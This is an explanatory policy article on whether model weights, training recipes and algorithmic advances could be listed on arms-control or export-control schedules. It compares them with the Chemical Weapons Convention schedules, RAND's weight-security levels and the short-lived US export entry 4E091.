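# Model weights and algorithmic advances on arms-control lists

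## What treaty lists control, and why weights and ideas fit them badly

Many arms-control agreements set a general ban or limit, then list in an annex the particular items, such as chemicals or missiles, that each state must declare, restrict or open to inspectors. Governments keep similar lists for export control, where an entry means that a company needs a licence to send the item abroad. Both kinds of list developed around physical things, which people can count and weigh and which are in one place at a time.

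An AI model is a different sort of object. Training produces a large file of numbers, the model's weights, which determine how the model turns an input into an output. To produce that file, the developer uses a recipe for that particular model and more general ideas that make training efficient. Some researchers and officials want international limits on the most capable models because they fear that such models could help people mount cyberattacks or build weapons, or could escape human control. Those limits would have to state what they cover, so it matters whether a treaty could list weights, recipes or ideas at all. No arms-control treaty yet lists model weights. The nearest precedent is the US export control list, which included the weights of certain advanced models from January 2025 until November 2026.

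### The three schedules of the Chemical Weapons Convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 bans the development, production, stockpiling and use of chemical weapons. It also set up the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague to check that states comply. As with AI, many dangerous items also have ordinary uses. Phosgene was a weapon in the First World War, and the plastics industry now makes it in bulk. The convention therefore sorts the chemicals that need watching into three lists, called schedules. According to UK government inspection guidance (2016), the schedules are ordered roughly by degree of commercial use and relevance to chemical warfare.

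Schedule 1 of the Chemical Weapons Convention lists chemicals that states have developed or used as weapons, and close relatives of these, all with little or no peaceful use. It includes the nerve agents sarin and VX, mustard gas and ricin. Schedule 2 lists chemicals that pose a significant risk but that industry does not make in large commercial quantities. Schedule 3 lists chemicals, such as phosgene, that pose a risk but that industry may make in large commercial quantities. States can change the schedules through a quicker process than a full treaty amendment, and changes made this way took effect in June 2020.

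The OPCW's *Chemical Weapons Convention* controls listed chemicals mostly by quantity. A state may keep Schedule 1 chemicals for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes, but the whole country may never hold more than 1 tonne of them combined, or acquire more than 1 tonne combined in any year. At the single small facility where a state does most of this work, no reaction vessel may hold more than 100 litres. For Schedules 2 and 3, the treaty sets no ceiling on peaceful production, and quantities determine who must report and whom inspectors may visit.

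| List | Examples | What a state must declare | Where routine inspection applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Sarin, VX, mustard gas, ricin | All facilities, except research, medical or pharmaceutical laboratories making under 100 g a year | All declared facilities |
| Schedule 2 | BZ (an incapacitating agent), thiodiglycol (a mustard precursor) | Plant sites above 1 kg a year of BZ, 100 kg of the other toxic chemicals, or 1 tonne of a precursor | Above 10 kg, 1 tonne and 10 tonnes respectively |
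| Schedule 3 | Phosgene, hydrogen cyanide | Plant sites making more than 30 tonnes a year of a listed chemical | Above 200 tonnes a year |

The 30 tonnes in Schedule 3 is a threshold for declaring a plant site, not a limit on production. A site may lawfully make 50,000 tonnes of phosgene, provided that its government declares the site and reports its production as a range (here, 10,000 to 100,000 tonnes). Governments must also declare sites that make large amounts of organic chemicals not on any schedule because, as the UK guidance notes, such plants are versatile enough to matter.

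Thresholds like these make sense because a chemical arsenal requires a large amount of material, and inspectors can track amounts of material. For each Schedule 1 chemical, the small facility must report every year how much it produced, consumed, received and shipped, and how much it had in store at the end. Suppose it starts the year with 6 kg of sarin, makes 3 kg, uses 2 kg to test gas masks and ships 1 kg to another member state. It should then hold 6 kg. If inspectors find 4 kg, the missing 2 kg need an explanation.

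### Substances on the list, knowledge off it

The Convention's schedules list substances, not synthesis routes. The entry for sarin gives a structural family, a chemical name and a registry number. An advantage is that the entry still covers sarin made by a new route, and the Convention's definition of a toxic chemical likewise applies whatever the method of production. The operator of a Schedule 1 facility must report the "methods employed" each year, but that duty attaches to the facility and its chemicals, so a chemist elsewhere who only knows the method has nothing to declare.

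The Convention covers misuse of knowledge through other articles. Article II defines a chemical weapon by purpose. Any toxic chemical or precursor counts unless it is intended for a permitted purpose and held in types and amounts that fit that purpose. The OPCW text states that the schedules "do not constitute a definition of chemical weapons". An unlisted poison can therefore be a weapon, while nitrogen mustard, which is on Schedule 1, can be a cancer drug. Article I forbids states to "assist, encourage or induce" anyone to do what the treaty bans. A government that taught an armed group to make sarin for an attack would break that rule even if no chemical crossed a border. Article VII requires states to make the banned activities crimes for people on their territory.

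Article XI of the Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, commits member states to facilitate the fullest possible exchange of scientific and technical information about chemistry for peaceful purposes, and not to maintain restrictions among themselves that would impede it. The convention is therefore only a partial precedent for a schedule of AI models. Weights would be a new kind of entry, and a schedule of ideas would go against the spirit of Article XI. The purpose test doesn't carry over easily either, because it targets people who intend harm, while part of the worry about advanced AI is that a well-meaning developer might still build something dangerous.

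### Holdings and transfers

A treaty schedule limits what a state may do at home. The United States may not keep 2 tonnes of VX in Utah, even if it never ships any. An export control list governs only transfers, so a firm may own as much of a listed item as it likes and needs a licence only to send it to a destination, or in some cases a person, that the rules cover. A government can also write and change such a list on its own.

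The US version is the Commerce Control List, maintained by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the Commerce Department. Groups of governments coordinate their lists to stop buyers from getting in one country what another has refused them. BIS's *Part 772*, the definitions chapter of the US export regulations, describes one such group, the Australia Group, whose members have agreed harmonised controls on precursor chemicals, biological agents and related equipment and technology. The Wassenaar Arrangement does a similar job for conventional arms and for goods with both civilian and military uses. The Australia Group in effect adds export controls to the chemical schedules, but the Convention also has its own transfer rules. Schedule 1 chemicals may go only to another member state, with 30 days' notice to the OPCW, and the recipient may not pass them on. Unlike export controls,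 the Convention also limits what the sender itself may have.

That difference is large for AI because the states with the most capable models train them themselves, and an export list doesn't limit what they train or keep. Cloud computing has exposed a second gap. According to the law firm WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS had advised that renting out computing power fell outside its rules because the provider sends the customer no commodity, software or technology. The November 2026 rule described there departs from that position for advanced chips in data centres, but the older reasoning still shows that a transfer list applies only when someone sends something. A person who uses a closed-weight model, whose developer keeps the weights and answers queries over a network, receives text or images but never the model.

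### Three words in export law

Export lawyers sort items into commodities, software and technology, terms whose legal meanings differ slightly from their ordinary ones. Under BIS definitions, a commodity is any article, material or supply that is neither software nor technology. Software is a collection of programs "fixed in any tangible medium of expression". Technology is information necessary to develop, produce, use, install, maintain or repair an item. It can take any form, including a blueprint, a formula, a conversation, or what a visitor learns by looking at a machine. Lawyers call the export of technology by email, telephone or lecture an intangible transfer.

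The US list entry 4E091 follows this scheme, with "4" standing for computers and "E" for technology (software would be "D"). BIS created the entry in January 2025 for the weights of certain advanced closed-weight models, and an interim final rule released in November 2026 removes it, according to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). The entry classified those weights as technology, in the same group as blueprints.

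Classifying weights as technology is understandable, because they contain no instructions; a separate program reads them and does the arithmetic. But the category covers information about an item, and the weights are, for most practical purposes, the item itself. A training recipe fits better because it is information for producing a particular model. A general idea about training fits worst. The US rule, as reproduced on the University of Washington's *General Technology Note* page, controls exports of technology that is "required" for the development, production or use of listed items. Controlled technology must therefore be tied to a listed item, and a general idea is not, since it helps with listed and unlisted models alike.

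### Weights, recipes and advances

Weights are numbers set during training. NTIA, the telecommunications agency in the US Commerce Department, describes them as parameters that encode what a model has learned, and lists the training data, the model's architecture and the training procedures among the other things that shape its performance. Each set of weights is specific to one model and can be sent as a large file. Someone who obtains it needs only suitable hardware and ordinary software to run the model, and can adapt it for far less than it would cost to train one from scratch.

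A training recipe is the data mixture, settings and procedure a developer used to train a particular model or family of models. Without the data itself, it may fill a few documents and some code. It can spread in more ways than weights can, because an engineer who changes employers can carry much of it in her head. But a recipient still has to gather the data, find the chips and pay for the training run to get a working model.

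An algorithmic advance is a general idea or method that gives more capability for the same computing power or data. A familiar example is the transformer, a network design that Google researchers published in 2017 and that most large language models now use. Such an advance may take only a few pages to explain or a few lines of code to implement, and people can pass it on in a conference talk or a conversation. It is not tied to any one model. It does not immediately give anyone a working model, but it can make every later training run cheaper.

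### One model, one drive, two hours

Of the three, weights come closest to being an object, so they are the fairest test of whether a list built for objects could stretch. Take a model with one trillion parameters and store each parameter in one byte:

10¹² parameters × 1 byte = 10¹² bytes = 1 terabyte

One terabyte of model weights fits on a single pocket-sized drive. Sending it over a 1-gigabit-per-second network line at full speed takes 8,000 seconds (8 × 10¹² bits at 10⁹ bits per second), or about 2.2 hours. On a line ten times faster, it takes about 13 minutes.

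A model's file size depends on how its weights are stored. A model with a trillion parameters fills 2 terabytes at two bytes per parameter but 500 gigabytes at half a byte, usually with some loss of quality. NTIA lists this compression, called quantization, among the changes users can make to a model without new data. Sarin has the same mass however it is packed, and doubling the mass roughly doubles the threat. Neither is true of the file size of model weights, so inspectors would learn very little from a threshold in bytes.

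The more serious problem is that copying information leaves the original in place. Suppose the facility with 6 kg of sarin instead held one copy of a trillion-parameter model. If an employee sent a duplicate abroad during the year, or a thief took one, the facility would still hold one copy at the end of the year. Inspectors comparing opening stock, production, shipments and closing stock would find no discrepancy.

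Counting copies would not solve this problem, because a laboratory with a thousand copies of a model knows no more than one with a single copy, and the extra copies matter only if it has the chips to run them. A developer also cannot take weights back once they are public. NTIA gives the example of Mistral AI, a French company that released its Mixtral 8x7B model through BitTorrent, a file-sharing system with no central host that could withdraw the file. Recipes and algorithmic advances are even harder to control, because people can take them out of a building without taking a file.

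People who accept all of this still disagree about what to control. Some would list the weights of the most capable models anyway, because weights are the finished product and, for closed models, only a few companies hold them. Supporters of such a list disagree about whether to exempt published weights, include them, or hold back future releases until someone has tested them. Others think weights are too narrow a target and would also restrict algorithmic research, because better methods let more people train a dangerous model with less computing power. Still others would leave information off the list and control chips, which a government can count, locate and stop at a border.

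## The case for listing the weights of the most capable models

The argument for listing weights begins with the fact that a model costs far more to make than to copy. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a study by the US policy research organisation RAND of how developers could protect their models from theft, cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief who has the weights avoids that expense and needs only the hardware to run the model and a description of its architecture, which the weights file itself may reveal. RAND estimated that running a model of that generation cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (pieces of words), or about 750 words. At that price, GPT-4's reported training cost would buy roughly 12 trillion words of output.

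Someone who steals a model's weights also escapes the developer's supervision. When users reach a closed model over a network, the developer can refuse requests, monitor for misuse and close accounts. According to *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, many safeguards are built into the weights, so an adversary with the file could remove them and pass on an unrestricted version. The agenda also says that a rival state could wipe out years of technological advantage by stealing weights.

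RAND calls the weights the "crown jewels" of a developer's work and gives practical reasons for guarding them first. A model's architecture is a small amount of information that many employees need to know and can remember. Training data often come from public sources. The weights of a leading model, by contrast, fill terabytes, and hardly anyone needs to read the whole file because users and most staff need only the model's answers. A developer can therefore keep the file on a few machines behind an interface that returns only answers. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026), a follow-up study for RAND, similarly notes that a developer can centralise weights on secured servers, while research insights are spread over code, documents, conversations and people's memories.

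Few companies also hold these weights. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025) suggests that international governance of the most advanced models can focus on five to ten of the biggest companies. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) places the firms that make the most capable models in the United States and China. An inspectorate could visit that many companies in a year. The small number depends on training staying very expensive, as Belfield acknowledges. It also leaves out anyone who has downloaded an open-weight model. RAND sees no value in securing particular copies of a model that is already public, so the case for a listing applies to closed weights and unreleased models.

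### The nonproliferation argument

Companies already have good reasons to protect their own weights, so the case for listing also needs a reason for states to owe each other duties about them. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, offers one. It argues that powerful states can deter each other from dangerous AI projects by threatening to sabotage them. Terrorists, it argues, are less predictable, so states have to limit what terrorists can get hold of, as they do with uranium and chemical precursors.

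Hendrycks and colleagues class model weights with weapons designs. Laboratories don't publish protocols for making bioweapons because a published "cookbook" stays available to everyone permanently, and weights likewise become "irreversibly proliferated" once someone posts them. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore propose an international agreement to prohibit the release of models above certain capability thresholds, such as the skill of an expert virologist. They cite the Biological Weapons Convention as a precedent. Germs multiply and are hard to control, which gave rival states a shared reason to keep biological weapons from spreading.

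Rival states may have reason to cooperate on securing model weights. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that the United States worked with both the Soviet Union and China on nuclear, biological and chemical arms, out of self-preservation. After the Soviet collapse, it set up the Nunn–Lugar programme to help contain unsecured uranium and chemical weapons in Russia, because it was safer if its old enemy guarded them properly. They apply this history mainly to AI chips, but they extend the conclusion to weights. A criminal group that steals a Chinese model can use it to attack American hospitals, so the United States and China each benefit when the other's developers have good security.

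They would settle for defences against well-funded terrorists and against insiders who leak for ideological reasons, because they call security that would keep out a superpower implausible. At most US AI companies, they say, more than a tenth of the researchers are Chinese nationals. Removing those researchers would drive talent abroad, and the company would still have to move everyone else to an isolated site. They also include the theft of weights among the covert steps that a state might take against a rival's AI project. Their argument therefore supports an agreement against publication and against theft by third parties much more than it supports an agreement that the United States and China will stop stealing from each other.

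### Five levels of security

A treaty that required states to secure model weights would need to specify the level of security. Most people in the field now use the vocabulary from a 2024 RAND study. Its researchers interviewed 32 experts, identified 38 ways to steal weights, from exploiting unpatched software to bribery and armed break-ins, and defined five security levels by the kind of attacker each should stop.

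| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Measures in RAND's benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted attacks | Multifactor login, access logs |
| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate effort | Weights only on servers, monitoring of copies across the network |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, well-resourced terrorists, insiders | Staff use the weights only through an interface that makes copying hard; two independent layers of defence |
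| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave; four independent layers |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Storage on a completely isolated network; eight independent layers |

Hendrycks and colleagues want to protect weights from terrorists and disloyal insiders, which corresponds roughly to SL3. At SL4, hardware limits how fast data can leave, which slows theft because the weights file is so large. At 1 megabit per second, stealing a one-terabyte model takes about 93 days instead of a couple of hours, but the hardware can still send users some 20,000 words of text a second. Some of RAND's experts thought such limits extremely useful, while others thought they would badly hamper legitimate work without stopping thieves.

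RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5 and that doing so would probably require help from national security agencies. It did not specify which level any particular model needs, so treaty negotiators would have to decide.

Progress since then seems to have been modest, though the public evidence is thin. Belfield wrote in September 2024 that no company met SL3. In *Security*, an undated talk on the site of the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, a speaker guessed that most leading developers were finishing SL2 and getting solidly to SL3, with a few perhaps starting on SL4, but stressed that no one states these levels publicly. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), security that holds against the most capable states could take many years to build. A treaty that required SL5 today would immediately put its leading members in breach.

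Governments have mostly used transfer rules. Woodward and Rogoyski recount that in June 2026, while entry 4E091 was still on the US list, Washington also directed a leading developer to obtain licences before giving any foreign person its two most advanced models. *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle* (MacCarthy, 2026) describes China moving towards similar control by requiring its most capable models to stay closed and limiting them to approved users. MacCarthy attributes both policies partly to fear that the other country would use the models for cyberattacks. Both governments therefore already want to keep weights from leaving, as a treaty would require, but their fear of each other will make it hard for either to disclose what it has.

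### What existing proposals ask for

Proposals for international agreements treat weights differently, and a treaty schedule of weights would combine elements that supporters have mostly proposed separately.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* proposes keeping a model's weights in a few physical locations, such as the data centre where the developer trained it and perhaps a few others, under security that another party can verify. The aim is to let outsiders monitor how people use the model, which requires monitoring every machine that runs it. Even a single copy kept anywhere else would run unmonitored. *AI Security Priorities* suggests storing the weights in special hardware so that states could make verifiable commitments about who has access to them.

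Belfield's "NPT for AI", named after the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, would control advanced chips and deny them to states without certified regulation. For weights, he relies on domestic rules that would require companies to tell their government how they protect them and to meet stricter standards as models improve. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US non-profit, has drafted a far more restrictive agreement. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), Article I would forbid states to develop or deploy superintelligence, or to let anyone under their jurisdiction work towards it. MIRI modelled this article on Article I of the Non-Proliferation Treaty and expressed its training thresholds as amounts of computing.

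*The AI issue America and China can cooperate on now* (The Wire China, 2026) proposes a more limited starting point, coordination between the two countries on open-weight models. Either government can download and examine those models, so neither would have to reveal a secret to begin talking.

Diplomacy is still far from any of this. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported in November that the two presidents had agreed that AI should not launch major military strikes on its own, and that neither side had explained how this would work. The same month, *United States Joins Eight Partners in AI Safeguard Accord* (EconoTimes, 2026) relayed a Financial Times report that nine governments would work together to safeguard AI technologies exposed to risks involving China. The accord is closer to the Australia Group, in which suppliers coordinate controls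 on others, than to a treaty between rivals.

MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, recommend limiting US–China talks to a modest exchange of technical practices and excluding export controls, open-source policy and access to US models. Negotiators would have to discuss those excluded subjects to write a list entry for weights.

### Four duties and what copying does to them

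A listing could require a state to declare its models, secure the weights, not transfer them, or not possess them at all. Copying affects these duties very differently. For example, a company that runs a popular model in ten data centres might keep 500 copies of the weights on the machines that serve its customers, which is normal for such a service.

| Duty | What the state promises | Effect of 500 copies in guarded data centres | Effect of one copy outside |
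|---|---|---|---|
| Declare | To report which listed models its developers hold | None, if it reports models and not copies | The report may now miss a holder |
| Secure | To keep every copy behind an agreed level of protection | Allowed, but each site needs guarding | Breach |
| Do not transfer | Not to send, sell or publish the weights | Allowed | Breach if someone sent it; a theft breaks the duty to secure instead |
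| Do not possess | To hold no copy | Breach | Breach, wherever in the country it is |

The duty to declare is compatible with unlimited copying because the other side wants to know that a model exists, who has it and what it can do. The duty not to transfer also allows unlimited copying at home, but a single copy sent abroad can defeat its purpose. The duty to secure doesn't limit the total number of copies either, but it does limit the number of places that may hold them, since RAND lists extra, less secure copies among the ways thieves get in.

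A ban on possession allows no copies, so compliance is almost impossible to prove. Inspectors can weigh a stock of VX and watch it burn, but a state could delete 500 copies of a model in front of them and keep one on a hidden drive. The ban makes more sense before anyone has trained the model, because it then works as a ban on training, and inspectors can look for a large data centre instead of a drive. That helps to explain why MIRI's draft sets its thresholds by the amount of computing rather than the number of copies.

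### An illustrative entry

The entry below is an illustration, and no government has proposed it. It covers every copy of the weights of general-purpose AI models, at any numerical precision, so a company can't avoid it by compressing the file.

| Tier | Models covered | Declare | Secure | Do not transfer | Do not possess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Match expert virologists, or the best human hackers, on agreed tests | Model, developer and every site with a copy | SL4 | No transfer to anyone, including publication | Only the state that trained and declared the model may hold it |
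| 2 | Give specialists substantial help with dangerous pathogens or cyberattacks | Model and developer | SL3 | Only to member states that meet SL3, with 30 days' notice | No restriction |
| 3 | Fall just short of Tier 2 | Model and developer | No duty | No restriction | No restriction |

The virologist threshold comes from Hendrycks and colleagues. The 30 days' notice comes from the Chemical Weapons Convention's rule for Schedule 1 transfers. Tier 1 stops at SL4 because RAND found SL5 out of reach. Tier 3 gives early warning, since a developer whose model falls just short of Tier 2 will probably have one that reaches it soon.

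If a company trains a Tier 1 model and runs it in three data centres, its government declares the model and the three sites. If the company then copies the weights to another 200 machines in those centres, nobody has to report it. If it wants to use a fourth centre, the government has to amend the declaration, and the new centre has to meet SL4. If an employee posts the weights on a public website, the state has failed in its duty to secure them, and the listing can no longer protect them because the copies cannot be recovered. The other members could still demand an explanation and better security for the next model.

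### Declaring what rivals cannot count

Critics object that a state gains nothing by declaring models its rivals can't count. They argue that an honest declaration would reveal which models the state has and where to steal them, while a dishonest rival could declare only two of its five. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) share a version of this worry in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, where they say that states may refuse to limit their own AI if they can't trust others to do the same, because limiting it alone could put them at a disadvantage.

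Inspectors would not need to count copies of the weights, which removes part of the verification problem. Rivals want to know about models, and the most capable ones are hard to conceal during training. Training takes thousands of chips running for months in data centres that use a great deal of power, and it involves many staff who might talk. A false declaration would have to match all of that evidence, and inspectors could compare it with the known use of computing power. Secrecy is also less of a problem than it seems, because developers announce most of their leading models to sell access to them, and governments could disclose the locations only to the treaty body.

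The state also gains from declaring its models, because in return the other side accepts a duty to secure its own. If China declares four Tier 1 models, the United States learns which companies must meet SL4 and can ask for evidence that they do. Without a declaration, Washington has no agreed standard to invoke when it suspects that one of those companies is careless. This benefit depends less on trust than a limit on numbers would. A state that hides a fifth model still has good reason to keep it from criminals, who could use it against that state too.

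The answer is weakest for stolen weights. A state that steals a model doesn't need to train it, so there is no large data centre to notice and no training staff who might talk. It could keep the file without declaring it. Weights are easy to copy, which is the reason for listing them, but this also makes stolen ones easy to hide. Declarations would therefore give rivals far more information about the models a state has trained than about those it has stolen. The thief would still need chips to run the model for many users, which is easier to detect than a file on a drive.

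## The US control on closed model weights, 2025 to 2026

The United States has already put the weights of advanced models on a control list, although only an export list. In the last week of the Biden administration, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. Most of it concerned AI chips, but it also created entry 4E091 for model weights. The rule took effect on 13 January 2025, and exporters had until 15 May to start complying. Two days before that deadline, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. The entry stayed on the list, unused, until BIS issued a rule rescinding it in November 2026.

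The text is still useful because its drafters had to decide which models to cover, what to leave out, how to treat weights trained in other countries and how well a holder should guard its copies. A treaty schedule of weights would raise the same questions.

### Why BIS added weights to chips

BIS had restricted exports of advanced chips since October 2022 to keep certain foreign militaries and intelligence services from developing advanced AI, but a government that can't buy the chips might still obtain a finished model. BIS argued that the weights were the part to guard. Developers often publish a model's architecture and supporting code, and outsiders can sometimes work them out when they aren't published. Without trained weights, however, the program produces meaningless output, and a government without the chips can't train its own weights.

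A complete ban on sending weights abroad would have hurt American companies, which may need to keep copies in foreign data centres to serve customers there well. BIS therefore chose a licensing system that let weights leave the country under strict conditions, mainly to companies from friendly countries. It hoped to slow the spread of each new generation of models, giving officials time to understand the risks and develop safeguards.

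### Counting to 10²⁶

Entry 4E091 covered the weights, which it calls "parameters", of any AI model trained with 10²⁶ or more arithmetic operations. Exporters had to count the operations in the main training run and in any later training, such as fine-tuning (adapting a model to a task), but not those used to collect and prepare data.

The entry illustrates the count with a very simple model, a single layer with N weights. For each training example, the computer first runs the layer forward, which takes 2N operations, and then works backwards to correct the weights, which takes another 4N. With D examples, the total is:

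operations = 6 × N × D

Researchers use the same formula as a rough estimate for whole language models, with D as the number of tokens in the training text. A model with one trillion weights, all of them active at every step, would reach the threshold after about 17 trillion tokens:

10²⁶ ÷ (6 × 10¹²) ≈ 1.7 × 10¹³

BIS considered computation a reasonable proxy for what a model can do, and said it would consider better measures when they became available. It saw no point in a lower threshold because weaker models were already stored around the world and available from foreign suppliers. The entry was aimed mostly at future models, since BIS described models at 10²⁶ operations as "the next generation" and knew of no open-weight model above that level.

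If the entry had counted only the final training run, a developer could easily have avoided the control through distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. The developer could have trained a large model in secret, used it to write training text for a smaller one, and exported the smaller one with some of the larger model's abilities. So if more than 10 per cent of a model's training operations used unpublished data from a single other model, the entry required the exporter to include the operations spent on generating that data. If the other model's weights were also unpublished, the exporter also had to include the operations spent on training it.

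For example, a developer trains an unpublished model with 9 × 10²⁵ operations. It then trains a smaller model with 2 × 10²⁵ operations, a fifth of them on text that the first model generated. The smaller model's own training reaches only a fifth of the threshold. The entry's method also counts the first model's training and the operations used to generate the text, so the total exceeds 1.1 × 10²⁶ and sending the smaller model abroad requires a licence.

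### Weights the entry left out

The entry did not cover published weights. BIS judged that the economic and social benefits of open-weight models outweighed their risks for the time being, though it left room to reconsider.

People often train open-weight models further for their own purposes, so the entry also left out models derived from published ones. The additional training could take up to 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations or 25 per cent of the training operations, whichever was higher. Suppose a company downloads a model trained with 9 × 10²⁵ operations and adds 2 × 10²⁵ of its own. The total passes 10²⁶, but the new model stays off the list because the added training is below the limit. If the company adds 4 × 10²⁵ and keeps the new weights private, it needs a licence to export them.

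The drafting here was careless. The introduction to the rule gives the limit as 2 × 10²⁵, not 2.5 × 10²⁵. The entry also defines the 25 per cent by reference to "Note 2", but has two notes with that number. One explains how to count operations in a model's own training, and the other concerns the number needed to match the best published model. A company near the limit would have had to ask BIS which reading applied.

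Closed models no better than the best open one were also exempt. An official or exporter would identify the most capable published model, judged on a combination of widely used tests, and estimate how many operations the most efficient published methods would need to match it. Closed models trained with fewer operations than that needed no licence. For example, if matching the best open model would take 3 × 10²⁶ operations, a closed model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ would be exempt, even though it was above the entry's own threshold. BIS reasoned that nobody would bother to divert a closed model when a better one was free to download. The entry would therefore cover fewer closed models each time someone published a stronger open one.

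Exporters could make this judgement themselves, using guidance from BIS or technical opinions from the US AI Safety Institute and the Department of Energy, or ask BIS to decide. The entry also stated that the number of operations needed should not fall as training methods improved. Otherwise, a more efficient training method could have put a model back under control after its developer had sent it abroad.

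### Who needed a licence

The licence requirement applied to every destination in the world, but the treatment of recipients depended on where they had their headquarters. A list attached to the rule named 18 places besides the United States: Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Australia, New Zealand, Canada and twelve European countries. Companies based there could receive weights without applying for a licence if they kept them in a secure facility outside China and other countries under a US arms embargo. BIS would start from a presumption of denial for companies based anywhere else, including Switzerland and two NATO allies, Poland and Portugal.

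The table shows how these rules apply to the weights of a closed model that is above the threshold and better than any open model. The developer is American unless otherwise noted.

| What happens | Treatment under the 2025 rule |
|---|---|
| The developer copies the weights to its own secure data centre in Brazil | No licence application |
| It sends them to a French company's secure data centre in Paris | No licence application |
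| It sends them to a French company whose data centre doesn't meet the security conditions | Licence needed, presumption of approval |
| It sends them to a Swiss company | Licence needed, presumption of denial |
| It sends them to a Chinese company | Licence needed, presumption of denial |
| A French developer trains the model in France on US-controlled chips and sends the weights to an Indian company | Licence needed, presumption of denial |
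| A person in Switzerland uses the model over a network | No licence |
| The developer publishes the weights | No licence |

BIS defended the presumption of denial by arguing that weights are easy to copy and that even one diverted copy could do extreme harm.

US export law treats the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's country, known as a deemed export. Applied to weights, this rule would have required licences for many foreign engineers at American AI companies. BIS exempted permanent regular employees of companies headquartered in the United States or one of the 18 listed places, so an Indian engineer at a Californian developer could keep working with the weights.

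### Weights trained in other countries

BIS also controlled some models that foreign developers trained abroad. It did this through a foreign direct product rule, which extends US export law to goods that companies abroad make with American technology. The rule covered weights that met the description in 4E091 if the developer had trained them on advanced chips that were themselves subject to US export law. BIS believed that no one could reach 10²⁶ operations without such advanced hardware, and found that many foreign developers were using chips made with US technology, so it expected the rule to cover much of the field. A covered model would remain covered even if someone later compressed or fine-tuned it on uncontrolled equipment.

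This gave Washington a say in transfers that involved no Americans, such as the French developer's sale to an Indian company in the table, but not in whether the French developer could train or keep the model. The rule came closest to limiting possession in a condition on a special permit for data-centre operators who wanted to import large numbers of chips. Without separate approval, permit holders could not train a model covered by 4E091 outside the United States and the 18 listed places, or rent out computing power for a company headquartered elsewhere to do so.

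BIS also wanted American cloud companies to watch for weights that might leave the country once a customer had trained them. Suppose a Gulf company sets up an American subsidiary, which rents chips in Virginia to train a model above the threshold. The weights are still in the United States, but the subsidiary could easily send them to its parent. In the rule, BIS told cloud companies to treat this as a warning sign, ask whether the customer meant to export the model, and either apply for a licence or tell the customer that it had to apply for one. A cloud company that ignored the sign risked liability for aiding and abetting a breach.

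### Free use over a network

BIS focused on where the weights of closed models were kept, and placed no new restrictions on people who used the models through an application or API. A hospital in Nairobi, for example, could use an advanced American model as long as the weights stayed in a guarded data centre. This let BIS control weights strictly while pursuing its aim of spreading the benefits of AI.

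The control left the developer to deal with misuse by remote users. For example, 4E091 would not have applied to a criminal who persuaded a chatbot to help with a cyberattack. In 2026 the Commerce Department used other legal powers to act on that kind of risk.

### The security conditions

Anyone who wanted to receive weights without a licence application had to store them in a facility that met a set of security conditions by 15 January 2026. Most of these conditions came from existing US government standards. The data centre had to meet the requirements for cloud services that hold the government's most sensitive unclassified data, and an accredited outside assessor had to confirm this every year. Server rooms could have no windows. The site needed either a guard patrol at all hours or an intrusion alarm with a 15-minute response.

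Under the conditions specific to weights, the operator had to keep them on machines that no other organisation used. For every interface through which someone could reach the weights, even indirectly, it had to work out the data rate needed for the interface's legitimate purpose and cap the flow at that rate. If someone could still extract all the weights in six months or less at the capped rate, the interface could provide access only through a narrow, well-defined channel, such as one that lets users send questions and receive answers.

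The six-month test translates into a speed. For a one-terabyte model:

8 × 10¹² bits ÷ 15.8 million seconds ≈ 500,000 bits per second

An interface that sent data faster than about half a megabit per second would therefore have had to use the narrow channel. That is roughly 10,000 words a second, which ordinary customer traffic from a popular model would easily exceed. RAND recommends similar rate limits, enforced by hardware, for its fourth security level, whereas the US rule let operators choose how to enforce them.

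The operator also had to vet staff. It had to keep anyone who had worked for the government, military or intelligence services of China or another embargoed country from entering the data centre unescorted. The rule did not exclude former employees of companies based in those countries, but it required additional checks on them.

The conditions also required operators to give "proprietary techniques used for advanced AI training" the same high security rating as the weights. This covers training recipes and unpublished algorithmic advances. BIS thought that closed developers' private algorithmic advances let them get more capability from the same computing power than open developers could.

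The rule did not create a list entry for techniques, however. An operator had to protect documents and code in its data centre that described them, but a company did not need a licence under 4E091 to send those documents abroad. An engineer who remembered a method could also use it in a new job. The rule made protecting techniques a condition for holding chips or weights, which is much easier to draft than a list entry because nobody has to list the techniques one by one. A treaty that took the same approach would require holders of listed weights to protect their research too.

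### Suspended by press release

On 13 May 2025, the Commerce Department announced in a press release that it had told its enforcement staff not to enforce the Diffusion Rule. It called the rule's policies "ill-conceived and counterproductive" and said the change would keep the United States at the forefront of AI innovation. It promised to rescind the rule formally and replace it later.

Those reasons, as given in GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), concern the rule as a whole, most of which dealt with chips. Commerce said the rule would have had severe negative effects on industry. That is little evidence about the control on weights in particular, because the rule also capped the number of advanced chips that most countries could buy, which affected far more companies than 4E091 did.

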